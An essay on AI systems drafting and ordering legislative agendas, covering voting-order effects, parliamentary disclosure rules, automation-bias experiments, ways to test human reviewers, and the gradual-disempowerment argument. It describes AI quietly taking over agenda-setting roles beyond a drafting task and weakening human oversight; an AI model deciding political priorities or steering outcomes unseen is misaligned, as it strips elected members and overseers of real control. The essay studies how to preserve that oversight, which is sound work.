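Suppose the council with the vacant plot lets an AI system prepare its agenda. The system schedules a vote between the clinic and the library, then a vote between the winner and leaving the plot empty. Many legislatures also vote on the status quo last. The chair signs the agenda, and all three members vote to adopt it. They then vote sincerely on the options, and the plot stays empty. The members approved the order of the votes without choosing it, and perhaps without noticing that a different order would have produced a library or a clinic.

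The vote to adopt an agenda is itself take-it-or-leave-it. If rejecting the agenda means the meeting can't decide anything, members will accept many agendas they dislike, just as they would accept the library director's budget to avoid a worse default.

The council can't solve this by voting on the order either. If members look ahead, each of the three orders under the amendment procedure leads to a different option, so members will rank the orders as they rank the options. Whichever order they adopt, two of the three members would prefer another. A majority vote therefore can't show that an order is neutral. But the council can require a named person to choose the order, explain the choice, and answer challenges from anyone who disagrees.

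Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) distinguish two kinds of autonomy in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*. An AI agent has task-autonomy if it can complete a task without direct human instruction, and role-autonomy if it can do a whole job, including choosing the tasks. They also argue that democracy involves deciding which goals to value as well as achieving them. A system that drafts a cycling ordinance at a council's request is doing a task, but one that decides that cycling should come before housing at the next meeting has taken over part of a councillor's role, even if it drafts nothing.

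### Five questions about any agenda

A council can check who owns its agenda without knowing how the software works:

| Question | Sign of ownership | Sign of approval only |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics? | A named person asked for each item | The system suggested items and a clerk accepted them |
| Who saw the missing options? | Members receive the rejected options, with reasons | Members see only the finished list |
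| Who can reorder or split the items? | Any member can propose a change and get a vote on it | Only the office that runs the software can change the list |
| Who answers for the result? | An official defends the choices in public | The official says that the software made them |
| Is there time? | Members can write an alternative before the vote | The agenda arrives the night before |

The question about missing options is the hardest to answer, but a record of the drafting helps. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use*, a standard for state agencies, requires them to keep audit trails of prompts, responses and reviews, and to prepare for possible public disclosure. Such records would show that a system had drafted a combined library and clinic before someone deleted it, but not options the system never wrote. Before the list is final, a council has to look for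 those options by asking people who want something different. It could also require its chair to name the strongest option she left out and explain why, since a chair who can't name one probably didn't choose the list.

Time affects all the other answers, because a right to challenge the agenda does little good if it expires before anyone can use it. If an agenda has 30 items of six pages each, a member who reads a page in two minutes needs six hours just to read it. Checking it takes much longer. The European Parliament's lawyers spent two days disproving one piece of wrong legal advice, and at that rate ten AI errors would take them 20 days.

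### What parliaments' rules cover

Parliaments are adopting AI faster than they are making rules for it. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary IPU data in which 88% of parliaments report using AI. It also describes "shadow AI", tools that staff and members use without their institution's approval. If a clerk asks a private chatbot to arrange the day's business, the parliament's records may not show it.

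The European Parliament relies on disclosure. Under rules from 2024, its staff must label work they did with AI's help, but members have no such duty yet. This gap matters because members decide which amendments to file. Stanciuc reports that the Parliament is preparing rules based on being open about AI use, keeping sensitive files out of public tools, and checking all work before it goes out. To bind members, it may first have to amend its rules of procedure. Guidelines at Canada's House of Commons are also meant for employees, according to the web page *AI in parliament resources*.

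A label disclosing that AI was used can prompt readers to look more carefully, but it doesn't give them any power over the agenda. If a clerk labels a voting order "prepared with AI", members learn that she used AI, but they still don't know what would have won under another order, and they have no new right to change it.

Rey reports that Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement. A document declared fully automated loses its institutional value, and nobody can cite it as an official source, however accurate it is. This gives staff a strong reason to involve a person, although a few token edits might be enough to move a document into another category. The declaration also describes how a document was made, which may have little to do with its influence. A person could write every word of a bill after an AI system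 had decided what to put in it.

Commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, are also arguing about the use of AI in drafting. *Should officials use AI to write laws?* (DiRienzo, 2026) reports that one commissioner wants rules for it. Dana Barrett, who accused two colleagues of using AI for four agenda items, called the practice "not just lazy, it's dangerous". But one of those items, as WSB-TV lists it, combined dissolving the county's ethics board with changing its ethics procedure. These may belong together, since a county without an ethics board needs some other way to handle complaints. Whether they should share a vote is a question about bundling, and it is the same question whether or not Marvin Arrington Jr., who filed the item, used AI to write it. Barrett made her accusation the night before the meeting, which left little time to examine the texts.

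Mark Egge, who spoke at a summit of US state legislatures in July 2026, argued that blanket requirements for human review are becoming outdated and that the amount of review should depend on the stakes. Rey interprets this to mean that fewer decisions will need a mandatory human check each year as systems build up a good record.

There is a good case for this approach because reviewers have limited time, and the rankings that Bredereck and colleagues tested suggest that changing the order of votes rarely changes the winner. A clerk could use software to estimate which option would win under each possible order and ask for a full review only when the winner changes. But if she judges the stakes by how an item looks, she will probably classify the voting order as routine scheduling, even though it decides the outcome in the vacant-plot example. A good track record can also mislead because it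 reflects errors that people notice, such as a citation to a law that doesn't exist, but not options that never reached the agenda.

POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernising legislatures, proposes a fixed boundary instead. Rey, whose newsletter the foundation publishes, explains that some functions would stay human permanently, such as voting, signing and authenticating the official record. Others, such as drafting, could involve more AI depending on the stakes. With a fixed list, nobody can shorten it a little each year by pointing to AI's good record. But voting, signing and authenticating all come at or after the end of the process. In the vacant-plot example, the agenda's order still decides who wins, even though humans cast every vote, sign the result and authenticate the record. The list would therefore also need to include choosing the agenda.

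The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) go further on oversight, but they include "drafting agendas" among the routine administrative tasks that AI could take over, alongside scheduling meetings and managing documents. That is reasonable when the items are independent and everyone knows in advance what they will be, but in a meeting with rival amendments it would hand AI the most important choice.

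Other parts of the guidelines could help if parliaments applied them to agendas. The IPU's *Ethical principles* describe three forms of supervision:

- With a human in the loop, a person mediates every decision the system makes.
- With a human on the loop, people can intervene during development and then monitor the system once it is running.
- With a human in command, people also consider the system's wider social, legal and ethical effects.

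The IPU warns that putting a person in the loop isn't always feasible for fast or high-volume systems. It also recommends giving a named position or body the authority to withdraw a system that doesn't meet set standards. In *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, the IPU also calls for rules on disclosing AI use in legislative work, expert validation of AI output, and auditability of the whole system. If an official can switch off the software that orders the agenda but members can't change a particular order, they have to either accept that day's agenda or shut down the whole system.

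The table compares how far each approach reaches.

| Approach | Drafting | Ordering and bundling |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, staff | Staff must label AI-assisted work | A label gives members no way to change either |
| European Parliament, planned rules for members | Openness and checking | Not part of the three announced ideas |
| Chile's Chamber of Deputies | A declaration on every institutional document | At most, a declaration on the agenda as a document |
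| Fulton County | One commissioner wants rules | Not part of the complaint |
| Mark Egge | Review depends on the stakes | Reviewed only if someone rates the stakes as high |
| POPVOX Foundation | More or less AI depending on the stakes | Not among the named human functions |
| IPU | Disclosure, expert checks and audits | "Drafting agendas" is a routine task for AI |

A broader political commitment may not close the gap. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that members want people to keep political responsibility and oppose leaving political decisions entirely to machines. If people vote on an agenda that software wrote, ordered and packaged, the decision is not left entirely to machines, but it could still be unclear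 whether people have kept political responsibility.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

All these approaches depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. Nobody has measured how often clerks or legislators notice a slanted agenda, but experiments in other fields show that people often miss a machine's mistakes.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in 1999. Some students monitored the instruments themselves, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. At several points, the aid failed to report something the instruments showed. Students without the aid responded to 97% of these events, while students with it responded to 59%. These mistakes resemble overlooking an option missing from an agenda, because the students stopped looking for things the computer hadn't pointed out. An agenda is harder to check in one respect, since a council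 has no instruments that show what was left out.

Expertise helps people stay in charge of the agenda, but not enough. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
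| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists could see the image and had years of training in reading it. A part-time councillor checking a zoning ordinance has less information and training to rely on, although she may have more time and can ask colleagues.

Slant seems even harder to notice than error. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, few people called their slanted writing assistant unbalanced, and those who agreed with it were even less likely to. So a council would do better to have a system checked by someone who expects to lose the vote than by someone who shares the system's leaning.

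Several changes to the reviewer's task seem to improve the results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer mistakes with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that naming a responsible official can improve the review as well as give the public someone to blame.

Making people think before they see the AI's answer can help too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI system. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation, but they liked these versions of the system less. A chair could similarly write down the options and a rough order before she opens the AI system's version. Busy officials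 may well dislike this too, and resist it.

AI can also help people check AI. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had people look for flaws in summaries, some of which were deliberately misleading. People found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques written by a language model. A legislature could use one system to prepare its summaries and another to look for flaws in them. The second system needs access to the full bill because it can't identify omissions from the summary alone.

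If one reviewer catches 59% of mistakes, two reviewers whose misses were independent would catch about 83%. A second reviewer helps less when both start from the same AI-written list, because they will tend to overlook the same missing option. She would help more by building her own list from the original requests.

A parliament can also test how carefully its reviewers check agendas, since a signature on an agenda doesn't show this. It can plant mistakes in test agendas, such as a missing amendment or an unrelated clause, and count how many the reviewers find. It would have to remove the planted mistakes before anyone voted.

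### Human chairs steer too

People who set agendas have interests of their own, so it would be unfair to compare AI-made agendas with those of an ideal chair who has none. Fulton County offers an example from a few weeks before its dispute over AI. *Fulton County creates new group to draft annual budget* (Williams, 2026) reports that two commissioners sponsored the plan for the group and will be the only commissioners on it this year. The plan passed with four votes, while Arrington abstained and Barrett left before the vote. Even if the two sponsors draft an excellent budget, writing the first draft gives them an advantage that doesn't depend on AI.

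That case does better than the council's AI-made agenda on one of the five questions, because everyone knows who the two sponsors are and can hold them responsible. On the other questions, software may do better than a secretive human, such as a chair who leaves an amendment off the list without recording why. Software can keep a record of every proposal it receives and what happens to it.

AI may also let more people write proposals. Chile's Chamber of Deputies has developed a group of AI tools for writing and amending bills. The IPU's *Bill drafting assistant* (2024) describes one that helps create bills and checks whether they are admissible, what majority they need and which existing laws they affect. The IPU's *Regulatory impact assistant* (2024) describes another that helps improve or amend a bill so that it is legally correct and feasible. A member with no legal staff could use tools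 like these to amend a sole drafter's proposal when there would otherwise be too little time.

Refusing such tools could make the imbalance worse. PSA Parliaments, a network of researchers on parliaments, cites an argument that governments often adopt AI early while legislatures fall behind in their ability to scrutinise it, which reinforces the executive's dominance. If ministers can produce a 300-page bill in a day and members must read it unaided, members lose influence even though the legislature itself uses no AI. The IPU recommends equitable access across parliament, which addresses this, but equal access won't produce rival proposals if every member's AI assistant tends to write the same one.

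The best argument for using software is that it can order amendments by a rule members publish in advance, such as starting with the amendment furthest from the bill. Anyone can then check whether the office followed the rule, whereas nobody can check a chair's private sense of what makes for an orderly debate. When the amendments differ only in a number, such as a library's budget, the check takes simple subtraction. People can therefore stay in charge of the agenda without placing every item by hand. Members have more control over the order if they adopt a rule, understand its effects and can change it than if they leave the order to a chair's discretion.

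Publishing a rule for the order of votes works only if the rule settles the order. If the rule ranks amendments by the size of the change, someone still has to judge whether a clinic is a bigger change than a park. If a language model makes that judgement, its answer may depend on how the clerk words her request, and she could keep rewording it until she gets an answer she likes. The office would have to publish the judgement as well as the rule, and let members dispute the judgement before voting starts.

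### Losing influence gradually

These replies compare one agenda with another, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about what happens over many years. It argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People influence these institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do that work, institutions will have less reason to respond to people, and voting and consumer choice may also become weaker controls. Competition encourages each organisation to hand more over to AI, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in others. The paper warns that the loss could be permanent.

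A committee chair who wants to hide a contract in a flood bill has traditionally needed a lawyer to draft it and a clerk to prepare the text. Either could object, warn a member or talk to a reporter. If an AI system does both jobs, the chair needs cooperation from fewer people, even though the formal rules haven't changed.

Competition between committees could then weaken the review. Suppose one committee spends two days checking each AI draft and another spends ten minutes. The second will have more bills ready when the chamber sets its calendar. The careful committee may cut its checks to keep up, and each cut will look reasonable if the last one caused no visible trouble. After several years, members may still have the right to reorder or split a bill but have no staff who can tell them what would happen if they did. If Rey reads Egge correctly, Egge's proposal would have a similar effect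 by design, because it would require less review as trust grew.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible process but don't establish how fast it would happen or whether it has begun in any legislature. Political competition also works against it, because politicians want control of the agenda and have good reason to notice when they lose it. Institutions can reverse course too, as Kingsland did when its council rescinded the data centre ordinance. But the council did so after an outside group intervened over a missing public hearing, which is a visible mistake of the kind people do catch. A slow decline in members' ability to write alternatives could be harder to catch because it would not break any rule.

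Councils could look for that decline by counting how many agenda items began with a person's request, how often members changed an AI-made draft or ordering, and how many rival proposals reached a vote. But if members changed 30 of 100 AI drafts in the first year and only 5 in the fourth, the drafts may have improved or the members may have stopped reading. Councils can help distinguish the two by planting mistakes in some drafts. If reviewers found 8 out of 10 planted mistakes in both years, better drafts are the likelier explanation, but if they found 8 in the first year and 2 in the fourth, they are no longer really checking the drafts.

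A council could also prepare one meeting a year without the system, from choosing the topics to setting their order. The agenda might be shorter and less polished than usual, but the exercise would show whether people can still produce one. If they can't, members have no practical way to reject the system's agenda, even if the rules allow it.
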